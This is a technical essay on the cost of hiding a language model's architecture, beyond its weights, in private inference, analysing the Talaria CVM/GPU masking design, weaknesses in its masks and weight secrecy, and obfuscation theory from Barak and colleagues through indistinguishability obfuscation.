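# The cost of hiding how a language model computes, beyond its weights, from the client

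## What a provider may want to hide, and from whom

Private inference lets a client get an answer from a provider's machine-learning model without the provider seeing the client's prompt or the client obtaining the model. With a large language model, the prompt may contain medical records, legal filings or a company's own code. The provider sells access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced.

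Running a language model requires both its weights and its structure. The structure specifies which operations to carry out and in what order, how large each layer is, which number formats to use and how to pick each word of the answer. Its main part is the computation graph, a diagram of the operations and the data that passes between them. Many private-inference systems keep the weights secret but let the client see the structure. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, Talaria, in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*. They write that hiding every other detail as well would "require heavy obfuscation or cryptography" and sacrifice speed and identical output. They give this as a reason for their design but do not test it.

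### What privacy means for each side

*A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) formally defines private inference. The client must get the same answer that the unprotected model would give. The provider must learn nothing about the prompt, and the client must learn nothing about the model except what the answer reveals. Cryptographers make "nothing" precise with a simulator, an algorithm that imitates one party's view of the exchange. If an efficient simulator that has only the prompt and the answer can produce messages that look just like those the client received, then the client learned nothing more from the real messages. The test for the provider works the same way, with a simulator that has only the model.

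Taken literally, this definition protects structure as well as weights, because the client's simulator isn't given the number of layers. Protocol designers usually avoid having to hide the architecture by declaring it public. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 systems. It defines model privacy as hiding both weights and architecture, but uses the term for weights alone when recording what the systems protect. Architecture, tensor dimensions and sequence length usually stay visible. A system described as providing "model privacy" may well reveal the model's full architecture to the client.

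In 55 of the 62 systems, the designers assume that the parties are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but study every message they receive. Defending against a malicious party, which may break the protocol in any way, takes more resources, and designers attempt it in only 4 systems.

### Weights and structure in one transformer layer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table holds one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up the $n$ tokens of a prompt gives a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. This matrix passes through a stack of similar layers.

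In a typical layer the computer first normalises each row of $X$, which brings its numbers to a standard scale. It multiplies the result by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values: $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$ and $V = XW_V$. Attention combines the three:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of columns in $Q$. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and multiplying by $V$ then gives each token a weighted average of the rows of $V$. Models do this several times in parallel, in separate "heads" with smaller matrices. Another weight matrix, the output projection, merges the heads, and a residual addition adds the layer's input to the result.

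The feed-forward part follows a second normalisation and computes $f(XW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, where $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as GELU. Another residual addition follows. At the end of the stack, one more matrix turns the last row into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule uses those scores to pick the next token. The model then runs again with that token added to the input.

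Huang and colleagues sort these steps by whether they multiply by weights. The projections and feed-forward layers do, while normalisation, attention scores, softmax, residual additions and sampling do not. Embedding tables belong with the weights because training sets every number in them.

Some supposedly weight-free steps use learned numbers. Layer normalisation, as Li and colleagues write it, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models with openly released weights, describes a learned bias inside the softmax of every attention head. A system that ran these steps on the client's side would reveal those numbers, but they are few. The larger model has 2,304 such biases (36 layers of 64 heads) among its 116.8 billion parameters, about 98% of which are in the feed-forward matrices.

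### What a client could read off the structure

The table compares two published models, the larger OpenAI model and the one in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), to show how much a provider could hide. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them.

| Detail | gpt-oss-120b | Solar Open |
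|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 48 |
| Width of $X$ | 2,880 | 4,096 |
| Query heads per layer | 64 | 64 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 8 | 8 |
| Width of one head | 64 | 128 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 128, plus 1 shared by all tokens |
| Experts chosen per token | 4 | 8 |
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 102 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 5.1 billion | 12 billion |

The last two rows follow from the shapes of the weight matrices and the number of experts chosen per token. Attention is the easiest part to work out. In gpt-oss-120b, the queries need a matrix of 2,880 by 4,096 (64 heads of width 64), the keys and values need two of 2,880 by 512, and the output projection needs one of 4,096 by 2,880. That makes 26.5 million numbers per layer and 0.96 billion over 36 layers, which matches OpenAI's published figure for attention. Attention is under 1% of this model. Nearly all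 the rest is in the experts, whose size depends on their inner width, which the table does not list. A client who sees the shape of every matrix in a secret model, including those in the experts, can calculate the model's size the same way and use it to estimate roughly what the model costs to run.

A provider may also want to hide details that concern the model's design more than its size. In the gpt-oss models, for example, attention alternates between layers that cover the whole context and layers that cover a window of 128 tokens. The expert weights use a number format called MXFP4, at 4.25 bits per weight. OpenAI calls the models' activation function unconventional because it clamps values and includes a residual connection. A provider may also want to hide its sampling rules and, sometimes, facts about training. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation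 Functions* (2023), which presents a two-party protocol, treats the mean and standard deviation of the training set as public, along with the type and dimensions of each layer and the range of whole numbers in which the protocol calculates.

Routing in a mixture-of-experts model involves both the model's structure, which the provider may want to hide, and the client's prompt. The number of experts and the rule for choosing among them are part of the structure, but the expert chosen for each token depends on the prompt. According to *SecMoE* (2026), in two-party protocols where the provider applies its own feed-forward weights, the choice of expert could reveal token-level information about the client's input. Keeping the routing on the provider's side hides it from the client but may expose the prompt to the provider.

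OpenAI published all of the above for gpt-oss, but for GPT-4 it withheld the architecture, including the model's size, citing competition and safety (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) score companies on what they disclose, with separate items for a detailed description of the architecture and for the number format of the model that customers actually get. They also observe that architectures have drifted away from the plain transformer, so calling a model a transformer tells an outsider less than it once did. A provider probably loses little by showing a conventional design, but it has more to lose if its advantage lies partly in the design.

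### Why the two kinds of secrecy collide

With an ordinary API, the client sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. This hides the model's structure without added overhead, except for whatever the answers and their timing reveal, but it lets the provider read the prompt and every intermediate value. If the provider instead sent the whole model to the client, the prompt would be completely protected, but the client would have both the weights and the structure.

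Compromise designs run part of the computation on the client's side, where the client can see it unless something else hides it. *Gecko* (2026) describes a system in which the user runs a general-purpose encoder without encryption, then encrypts the resulting features and sends them to a server, which applies its private predictor to the encrypted data. This works because the encoder is already public and contains nothing specific to the service. A provider whose whole design is proprietary has no public part to give the client.

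The conflict does not arise with an open model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) treats the architecture and weights as public and protects only the client's input. Hiding the model's structure adds overhead when the client's prompt and the provider's design must both stay secret in the same run.

### Four families of methods

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but hides how. The client could run an obfuscated model on its own machine, so the prompt would never leave that machine.

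Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets parties compute a joint result by exchanging messages, without revealing their inputs to each other. In one version, called a garbled circuit, one party encrypts a whole circuit and the other evaluates it once without learning the values on its wires.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows computation on data without decrypting it. The client sends an encrypted prompt, the provider runs the model on it without being able to read it, and only the client can decrypt the answer.

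A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a program and its data from the machine's owner. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is one form of TEE. Remote attestation lets an outside party check which code the hardware has loaded before trusting it with a secret.

### Three grades of hiding

These methods differ in how much of the model they conceal, and a claim about cost means little until it names the grade.

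Most often, the provider hides only the weights, and the client knows every operation and size. *ROSETTA* (2026), for example, presents a two-party protocol for language models that keeps the weights and the input private but assumes that both parties know the architecture. Plain garbled circuits hide little more. According to *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025), the encrypted tables and the data that accompany them reveal high-level features such as the number of layers.

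*Operations hidden, sizes public* is a stricter setting in which the client knows how large the computation is but not which operations it contains. The client therefore cannot distinguish two models of equal size that use different activation functions or a different order of steps. Cryptographers use the term "private function evaluation" when the function, as well as the data, is one party's secret.

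In the grade *everything hidden up to a bound*, the provider also hides the sizes, so the client learns only that the model fits within some public maximum. The provider does this by padding the model with unused size or dummy work. To make a 36-layer model look like a 48-layer one of the same width, it runs 12 dummy layers, a third more layers than the model needs. Some bound always remains, because any computation that finishes does a finite amount of work. Universal circuits, which can act as any circuit up to a given size, belong to this grade. FHE can come close, because the client never receives the model, but strictly meeting this grade also requires circuit privacy, which means that the encrypted result reveals nothing about the computation except its output.

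There is reason to expect higher grades to require more resources. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses it for zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that an answer came from its model without showing the model. Hiding the architecture tends to make these proofs more complex and to rule out shortcuts that fit one particular architecture. The same reasoning plausibly applies to private inference. Das and colleagues find that softmax, GELU and normalisation use most of the resources under encryption, while matrix products use comparatively few. A protocol that must conceal which of these operations it is computing may have to treat every step as if it were one of the demanding ones. This reasoning suggests that higher grades require more resources, but it does not show how much more.

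### How to count the cost

Overhead means the extra time, traffic, memory or storage that a method needs compared with ordinary inference on the same model. Papers measure it differently. Das and colleagues audited 62 systems and found that the reported figures cover the whole run for 42 of them and only the online phase, which excludes earlier preparation, for 11. They also checked all 1,891 possible pairs of systems and found one pair with matching assumptions.

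The overhead of hiding a model's architecture is the extra overhead a system incurs when it hides its operations as well as its weights, rather than its weights only. A slow protocol with a public architecture shows that hiding prompts and weights adds a lot of overhead, but it doesn't show how much more hiding the architecture would add.

Exact output, which Huang and colleagues call output invariance, means that the protected model returns what the unprotected model would have returned. This can mean the same tokens or the same bits in the numbers behind them. Matching every bit guarantees the same tokens if the sampling rule and random seed are fixed, but the tokens can match even when the numbers differ slightly. A rule that always takes the top-scoring token gives the same text as long as small errors don't change which token scores highest. When two tokens nearly tie, an error can reverse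 their order and change the rest of the answer. Many cryptographic systems aim for neither kind of exactness, because they replace softmax and GELU with polynomials better suited to encrypted arithmetic. Das and colleagues class 40 of their 62 systems as approximate, 14 as running a modified model and only 7 as exact.

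## A system that hides the weights and shows the rest

Talaria splits the computation in each layer of a language model between two machines. The provider's ordinary cloud GPU holds the weights and does almost every multiplication that involves them. A confidential virtual machine (CVM), which the client checks before use, does the rest. Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at Peking University and Tencent, presented the system in July 2026 as a way to keep prompts and answers from the provider without giving the client the weights. They deliberately left the model's structure visible to the client.

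### How the work is divided

The provider supplies the CVM and chooses the software it runs. The client checks that software through remote attestation before sending its prompt over an encrypted channel. The CVM turns the prompt into embeddings and carries out the steps that don't multiply by weight matrices, from normalisation to sampling. It also keeps the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The GPU computes the projections and the feed-forward matrix products.

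In each layer, the two machines exchange data once for the queries, keys and values, once for the output projection, and twice for the feed-forward part. The feed-forward part needs two exchanges because the nonlinear function in the middle gives the right result only on unmasked numbers. A 36-layer model therefore needs at least 144 exchanges per generated token.

In Huang and colleagues' pseudocode, the CVM looks up the embeddings itself, so it needs the whole embedding table as well as the few learned numbers in the normalisation steps.

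Talaria has three goals. The provider must be unable to distinguish between two prompts of the same length if their answers are also the same length. The client must be unable to determine the weights uniquely. With a fixed sampling rule, the answer must match the original model's. The goals assume that both parties follow the protocol and that nobody attacks the hardware physically or through side channels. None of the goals concerns the model's structure, and the formal definition explicitly treats tensor shapes as public.

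### Masking a multiplication

Let $E$ be the matrix that enters a multiplication, with one row of $d$ numbers for each of $n$ tokens, and let $W$ be a $d \times d$ weight matrix. The provider could work out the prompt from $E$, so the CVM adds a random matrix $M$, called a mask, and sends $E+M$ to the GPU. The GPU returns $(E+M)W$, which equals $EW + MW$. To get $EW$, the CVM has to subtract $MW$, but it doesn't know $W$, and the provider must not learn $M$.

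Huang and colleagues get around this by building the mask from a public part and a private part:

1. During setup, the CVM draws a public matrix $M_{pub}$ with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, where $m$ is smaller than $d$. The GPU multiplies it by the weights and returns $R_{pub} = M_{pub}W$.
2. For each new token, the CVM draws a secret matrix $M_{pvt}$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns and computes the mask $M = M_{pvt}M_{pub}$.
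3. The CVM sends $E + M$, and the GPU returns $(E+M)W$.
4. The CVM subtracts $M_{pvt}R_{pub}$, which equals $MW$:

$$O = (E+M)W - M_{pvt}R_{pub} = EW$$

A small example has one token and $d = 2$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{pub} = [1,1],\quad M_{pvt} = 5,\quad E = [1,2]$$

The setup gives $R_{pub} = [2,4]$. The mask is $[5,5]$, so the GPU receives $[6,7]$ and returns $[12,27]$. The CVM subtracts $5 \times [2,4] = [10,20]$ to get $EW = [2,7]$.

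*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) extends Slalom, a 2019 system by Tramèr and Boneh, to language models. In Slalom, the trusted hardware itself computes the mask's effect, so it can use any mask. Talaria's CVM doesn't hold $W$, so it can only cancel masks that it builds from $M_{pub}$.

A CVM that makes a fresh mask for each weight matrix does about as much arithmetic as it would if it held $W$ and computed $EW$ directly. By default $m$ is half of $d$, so for a square weight matrix, computing $M_{pvt}R_{pub}$ and $M_{pvt}M_{pub}$ each takes half as many multiplications as computing $EW$. The CVM can do some of this arithmetic before the prompt arrives, because the masks don't depend on the prompt's content.

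### What the tests measured

Huang and colleagues tested Talaria on a server with eight NVIDIA GPUs that support confidential computing. They used six open models: Llama 3 with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 (the default) and 32 billion. The test texts were Midjourney image prompts, Wikipedia articles, patient notes and samples of gpt-oss-20b's output. A fifth of each dataset stood in for the clients' private prompts, and the attacker could train on the rest.

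The main attack, TokenInfer, trains a small neural network to map the numbers that reach the GPU back to the tokens that produced them. On average, it recovered 97.56% of prompt tokens and 97.51% of response tokens without protection, and 1.34% and 1.25% with Talaria. Earlier work on such attacks treats recovery above 40% as enough for a plausible reconstruction. The results were similar on all six models. On Qwen3-8B without protection, the attack recovered fewer tokens from deeper layers (98–99% at layer 1, 83–84% at layer 10), while with Talaria it recovered between 1.1% and 1.5% throughout.

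Two other defences did much worse. Cape, which replaces words in the prompt before sending it, left about 85% of prompt tokens recoverable. SPD processes the prompt inside a CVM but generates the answer with the provider's help, and the attack recovered 97.51% of the response tokens.

Huang and colleagues measured speed with 1 to 32 clients running at once, each sending ten prompts and receiving 100-token answers. The closest comparison is with "full isolation", which gives every client a CVM with its own complete copy of the model. As the number of clients grew, latency rose steeply under full isolation and more slowly under Talaria. The results are plotted without exact times, so the size of Talaria's advantage is hard to state. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to full isolation's duplicated models, which force the system to keep switching between clients. Talaria also had the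 shortest wait for a first token among the CVM-based systems, although none of them can batch prompts from several clients, as an unprotected server can.

The paper reports that on Qwen3-8B with a 256-token input, Talaria's CVM needs 8.30 GB of memory, against 16.24 GB for full isolation. The saving is almost half because $R_{pub}$ has half as many numbers as $W$. With 4,000 tokens, the figures are 12.10 GB and 19.86 GB. Unprotected inference needs 0.23 GB for the shorter input and 3.77 GB for the longer one, so Talaria saves memory only compared with other systems that give each client a CVM. For 32 clients with 256-token inputs, its CVMs would need about 266 GB in total.

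Talaria's answers matched the unprotected model's token for token in these tests. But the model's structure was visible in every run, so the measurements don't show how much slower Talaria would be if it hid that too.

### Directions that the mask leaves open

The 1.34% figure comes from particular attacks, and the mask has a gap that a better attack might use. Every mask is a combination of the rows of $M_{pub}$, which the provider knows. In the example, both entries of the mask are therefore always equal. When the provider receives $[6,7]$, it can subtract the first entry from the second and get 1, which is also the difference between the entries of $E$. No choice of $M_{pvt}$ changes this. In a model with 4,096-number hidden states, the default setting leaves 2,048 directions unmasked.

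Huang and colleagues warn in their Appendix B.2 that if the mask stays in a publicly known subspace, an attacker can project the data onto the remaining directions and recover information exactly. In Appendix B.3 they accept that Talaria's mask does stay in such a subspace and call this a deliberate trade-off. A larger $m$ hides more of the prompt, but $m$ has to stay below $d$ or $R_{pub}$ would reveal $W$. The first of their formal goals therefore fails as stated, because the provider can tell two prompts apart whenever their hidden states differ in an unmasked direction.

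In response, they kept only the unmasked directions and ran TokenInfer on those. With $m = 0.5d$, the attack recovered 1.24% of the tokens in the Midjourney prompts. With $m = 0.01d$, it recovered 6.35%, still far below the 96.87% it recovered without protection.

This is weak evidence that the open directions are harmless. At $m = 0.01d$, the attacker sees 99% of the directions unaltered, so an attack trained on those directions should do nearly as well as one on the unprotected model. The paper doesn't describe any retraining on the projected data. If the attack network was trained on complete hidden states, it may have scored poorly only because the projected data was unlike its training data. Batan Arachchige and colleagues were more careful. Their attack recovered almost 80% of a prompt from unmasked data, and they also trained it on noisy data before concluding that their masks defeated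 it.

In related systems, an attacker can remove masks that are predictable. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) studies designs that put a provider's model on the user's own device and use trusted hardware to protect its weights. To save time, the hardware builds all its masks from a small fixed set of secret vectors, ten in the paper's main example. The attacker submits inputs of zero, so that only masks come back. After collecting slightly more masks than there are secret vectors, the attacker computes the subspace that contains every mask, and then a filter that removes the masks. In a simulation of one such protocol, the attack recovered the secrets of a Llama 3 8B layer in about six minutes.

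Fresh masks would have stopped this attack, but they were slow. For a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with precomputed ones. Talaria uses far more than ten vectors, which leaves fewer directions unmasked. But its vectors are public, so the provider can build the filter without collecting anything.

Another of Talaria's rules could expose $E$ completely. Huang and colleagues require separate public matrices for the query, key and value weights, yet all three multiply the same input. Suppose the query weights use $[1,1]$ with the secret number 5, as before, and the key weights use $[1,-1]$ with the secret number 3. For $E = [1,2]$, the provider receives $[6,7]$ and $[4,-1]$. The difference is $[2,8]$, and only $5 \times [1,1] - 3 \times [1,-1]$ produces it, so the provider learns both masks and can subtract either one to recover $E$. With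 $m = d/2$, the same calculation generally works at full size, because the two public matrices together cover all $d$ directions. Sending the input once, under a single mask for all three multiplications, would prevent this but break the rule. The paper doesn't discuss the problem.

### What keeps the weights secret

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the structure visible, besides the expected loss of speed and exact output from hiding it. They argue that the steps outside the weights are "largely standardized and often public", whereas the weights are the provider's core intellectual property. They add that watching these steps doesn't help a client recover the weights.

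Their argument that the weights stay secret starts from $R_{pub}$, which they call a sketch of $W$. Each column of $W$ contains $d$ unknown numbers, and the sketch provides only $m$ equations for them. In the example, $R_{pub} = [2,4]$ shows that the first column of $W$ adds up to 2 and the second to 4. Infinitely many matrices besides the true one fit these sums, such as the one with rows $[1,0]$ and $[1,4]$, so no amount of computing power can identify $W$ from the sketch alone.

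However, the CVM has much more than the sketch. For each multiplication, it holds both $E$, which it masked, and $EW$, which it recovered. In the example, $E = [1,2]$ and $EW = [2,7]$. Suppose a second token gives $E = [0,1]$ and $EW = [0,3]$. Then $[0,3]$ is the second row of $W$, and subtracting it twice from $[2,7]$ leaves the first row, $[2,1]$. Anyone who can read both pairs can therefore compute all of $W$.

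The sketch makes this easier, because each of its rows works like another pair. In the example, knowing that $[1,1]$ becomes $[2,4]$ and $[1,2]$ becomes $[2,7]$ is enough to find $W$. At the default setting, a client who could read the CVM's memory would need $d/2$ independent rows on top of the sketch. For Llama 3 8B, that means 2,048 rows for most matrices and 7,168 for the last feed-forward matrix, which has a wider input. Each token supplies one row for every matrix. Rounding errors and nearly identical rows would increase the number of rows needed, but a client can get more rows by sending more text.

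Huang and colleagues acknowledge in Appendix B.4 that a client who could read $E$ and $EW$ could collect enough pairs to reconstruct $W$, and that Talaria relies on attestation and isolation to prevent this. The underdetermined equations help only against a client who sees only the sketch. The weights are therefore secret because the provider restricts the CVM, which has to withhold its contents from the same client whose prompt it protects.

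The formal definition doesn't reflect this, because it treats the client and the CVM as one party and includes the KV cache in what that party sees. The values in the cache are the products of each layer's input and its value weights. In the first layer, the input is the normalised embeddings of the prompt. A party with the prompt, the embedding table and the cache therefore has the input-output pairs it needs to solve for the first layer's value weights.

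Under Appendix B.4, the provider may issue only one sketch per weight matrix. If a second CVM used $[1,-1]$ in place of $[1,1]$, it would receive $[2,-2]$, and two clients who compared sketches could work out $W$ by adding and subtracting them. The provider must therefore make every CVM use the same $M_{pub}$, even though the protocol has the CVM draw it at random.

The client must also not already know anything useful about the weights, such as their number format. If the client in the example knew that every weight was a whole number from 0 to 3, only nine matrices would fit the sketch instead of infinitely many. Providers store weights in coarse formats, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. For a full-size matrix, searching the candidates could still take far too long, but then the protection would depend on how hard the search is.

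If the CVM's isolation can keep $E$ and $EW$ from the client, it could in principle also hide the code, and with it the model's structure, without any new cryptography. But the client trusts the CVM because attestation lets it check which software is running, and a client who can't inspect that software can't rule out that it forwards the prompt to the provider. An auditor whom both sides trust could inspect the software for the client, though the client would then have one more party to trust. Huang and colleagues mention only obfuscation and cryptography as ways to hide the structure and omit this option, which is close to their own design.

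### Whether the structure is worth hiding

How much this matters depends on how valuable the structure is, and the designers of these systems mostly treat it as having little value. Batan Arachchige and colleagues equate a provider's intellectual property with its learned weights. Saini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the complete architecture.

This view is reasonable because the same few operations appear in most published language models. That is why Talaria can divide the work the same way for Llama and Qwen models. The sizes vary more, as seen in the dimensions Saini and colleagues list for five published models. The last column gives the inner width of the feed-forward part divided by the width of the hidden state.

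| Model | Hidden width | Feed-forward width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 14,336 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 21,504 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 28,672 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 (123B) | 12,288 | 28,672 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 53,248 | 3.25 |

A client who knew only that a secret model was a transformer wouldn't know which of these proportions the provider had chosen. With mixture-of-experts designs such as gpt-oss-120b (2025) and Solar Open (2026), the client would have even more to guess, including the number of experts per token and, for gpt-oss, an unconventional activation function. The list of operations can fairly be called standardized, but the details of each operation are less so.

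Mixture-of-experts models would also be harder for Talaria to run. All six models in the tests are dense, so they use all the weights in every layer for every token. With a mixture-of-experts model, the CVM would read the router's scores and request particular experts from the GPU. The provider would see which experts each token needed, the leak that the SecMoE paper warned about. The CVM could hide its choice by requesting every expert and discarding most of the results. For gpt-oss-120b, that would mean running 128 experts per token instead of 4, or 32 times as much expert computation.

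The evidence that the structure is "often public" has a selection bias, because it comes from companies that chose to publish their models. A company that has published its weights doesn't need a system that hides them. Talaria is for providers that keep their weights secret, and they may keep the structure secret too. OpenAI published both the weights and the structure of gpt-oss, but neither for GPT-4.

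Still, a provider's secrecy doesn't prove that its model's structure is valuable. Keeping the architecture secret adds no overhead with an ordinary API, so a company may withhold details that would be little use to competitors. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture for safety as well as competitive reasons, and safety has nothing to do with commercial value. A better test would be how much speed or hardware a provider would give up to hide the structure from a client, which Huang and colleagues don't estimate.

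## What the proofs say about hiding a whole computation

Cryptographers have proved many results about the methods that Huang and colleagues set aside as too slow for hiding a model's structure. Some of these results apply to every possible method, and others only to the methods found so far.

### Why no general obfuscator is perfect

Ideally, the client would receive a program that runs the model, and studying its code would reveal no more than entering prompts and reading the replies. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) calls this the "virtual black box" property.

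Barak and colleagues define an obfuscator as something that turns a program $P$ into a new program $O(P)$ that computes the same function. $O(P)$ may be larger and slower than $P$ only by a polynomial amount, but that can still make it far too slow to use. To be secure, anything an attacker can efficiently work out from the full text of $O(P)$ must also be something they could efficiently work out by running $P$ and seeing only its outputs. Barak and colleagues weakened this condition as far as they could, so that it covers only attackers who want a single yes-or-no fact about the program. They then proved that no obfuscator meets even the weak condition for all programs.

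Their proof uses two small programs that share two secret random strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each perhaps 128 bits long:

$$C(x) = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x=\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad D(P) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(\alpha)=\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$C$ works like a password check. $D$ takes another program as its input and tests whether that program turns $\alpha$ into $\beta$. Someone who can only query the two programs will almost certainly see nothing but zeros, because each guess at $\alpha$ has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being right. Someone who has the obfuscated text of both can run $D$ on $C$. Obfuscation doesn't change what $C$ computes, so $C$ still turns $\alpha$ into $\beta$ and $D$ returns 1. If the provider had swapped $C$ for a program that always returns 0, $D$ would return 0. Having the text therefore lets someone distinguish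 the two cases, which they couldn't do with queries alone.

Barak and colleagues combine $C$ and $D$ into a single program that no obfuscator can protect, adding one input bit that selects between them. An attacker can separate the two again by fixing that bit. Circuits need a more elaborate $D$, because a circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length and the obfuscated $C$ may be too long to fit.

Barak and colleagues also built programs whose complete source code an attacker can recover from any equivalent program. The impossibility result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, or if the obfuscated program may make occasional errors but must still be right with high probability on every input. A provider that accepted such errors would therefore still not get a perfect general obfuscator.

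These extensions assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The theorem needs no assumption for obfuscators that run in polynomial time, because such an obfuscator would provide a one-way function, which is enough to build the counterexample.

Perfectly obfuscating a particular language model might still be possible, because the theorem only rules out obfuscators that work for every program. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived". But they also show that an obfuscator can't avoid the problem just by handling only simple programs. If factoring large numbers is hard, the counterexample fits into circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. Those circuits closely resemble a basic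 neural network, so a perfect obfuscator for language models would have to exploit something more specific about them than a limited number of layers. Barak and colleagues think it is more promising to restrict what the programs do, and they mention existing methods for programs that respond to only one secret input.

### What indistinguishability obfuscation promises

Since the ideal is out of reach in general, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Take any two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ that compute the same function and have the same size $k$. An obfuscator $O$ achieves iO if every efficient algorithm $A$ behaves almost identically on the two obfuscated versions:

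$$\left|\Pr[A(O(C_1))=1] - \Pr[A(O(C_2))=1]\right| \le \varepsilon(k)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $k$. The client can then see what the program computes, but not which of the equivalent circuits of the same size the provider started from.

The condition on size matters even for tiny circuits. The formula "$a$ and ($b$ or $c$)" needs two gates, and "($a$ and $b$) or ($a$ and $c$)" needs three. They always give the same answer, but iO's guarantee doesn't cover this pair, because the obfuscated versions may differ in length. The provider first has to pad the shorter circuit with a gate that doesn't change the output, such as one that computes "$a$ and $a$". iO then hides which formula the provider used.

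The provider of a language model has a similar choice. In gpt-oss-120b, 64 query heads per layer share 8 key-value heads. A model with 64 separate key-value heads, in which each group of 8 holds identical copies, would compute the same function. Obfuscation could hide which design the provider had chosen, but only if the provider padded the smaller one. The copies would add about 20.6 million parameters per layer and 0.74 billion over 36 layers, or roughly 15% on top of the 5.1 billion that the model uses for each token.

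The definition covers only programs that compute the same function, and most design choices change the function. Replacing one activation function with another, for example, changes the answers at least slightly. Two models with different weights also rarely agree on every prompt, so the definition usually doesn't cover them either.

Another argument from Barak and colleagues partly fills this gap. Suppose a rival obfuscator turns circuits of size $k$ into circuits of size $q$.

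1. The provider pads its original circuit to size $q$ and applies iO to it.
2. Now imagine that the provider had used the rival obfuscator instead and then applied iO to the rival's output.
3. The padded original and the rival's output have the same size and compute the same function, so nobody can efficiently distinguish the results of steps 1 and 2.
4. Anyone who holds the rival's output can apply iO to it themselves. Whatever they can learn from the result of step 1, they could therefore have learned from the rival's output.

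So iO hides at least as much as any other obfuscator whose output length depends only on the size of its input. Cryptographers call this relative guarantee best-possible obfuscation. If some obfuscator can hide a model's activation function, iO can too, but the argument doesn't show that any obfuscator can. The provider also has to pad the model to the size of the other obfuscator's output, which may be enormous.

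The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) compares only circuits of equal size, so a better construction can't remove the need for padding. An obfuscated model may still reveal roughly how large the original was unless the provider pads it to a public maximum size.

### What known constructions of iO require

Barak and colleagues left open whether efficient iO exists. Jain and Jin report in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* that later researchers built it from well-founded assumptions. Breaking it would therefore require solving problems that cryptographers have good reason to think are hard. The open questions are now mainly about size and speed.

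On size, no theorem requires a large increase. Ananth, Jain and Sahai observed that general constructions had always multiplied a program's size by at least the security parameter, a number that sets how hard an attack should be. At a common value of 128, an 8-billion-parameter model stored in 16 GB would grow to at least 2 TB. They reduced the factor to 2 for Turing machines (programs that can loop and stop early) with a limit $L$ on input length. The obfuscated machine has size

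$$2|M| + \text{poly}(\lambda, L)$$

where $|M|$ is the size of the original and $\lambda$ the security parameter. They encode the machine with ordinary cryptography and obfuscate only a small circuit that prepares its inputs, so the expensive step doesn't depend on the size of the machine. The first term would come to 32 GB for the same model. The second term is some polynomial that they leave unspecified, and it could be far larger than the first. The formula also covers only storage and gives no running time.

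Looping programs can also stop early, whereas a circuit does the same work for every input. An obfuscated circuit that can output up to 1,000 tokens does the work for all 1,000 even when the answer is ten tokens long. An obfuscated Turing machine can stop after ten, but its running time then reveals the length of the answer.

Long prompts are a separate problem because, as Jain and Jin report, the security proof of every known general construction weakens exponentially as the input gets longer. The proofs have to establish that two programs agree on all inputs, and they do this one input at a time. *IO Construction*, an exposition of one route to iO, describes a case in which the loss is about $2^{n^2}$ for an input of $n$ bits, so the designer must compensate with a security parameter significantly larger than $n^2$. At 17 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of up to 131,072, a 100-token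 prompt has 1,700 bits. The security parameter would then have to exceed about 2.9 million, compared with the usual 128, and the obfuscated program grows with it.

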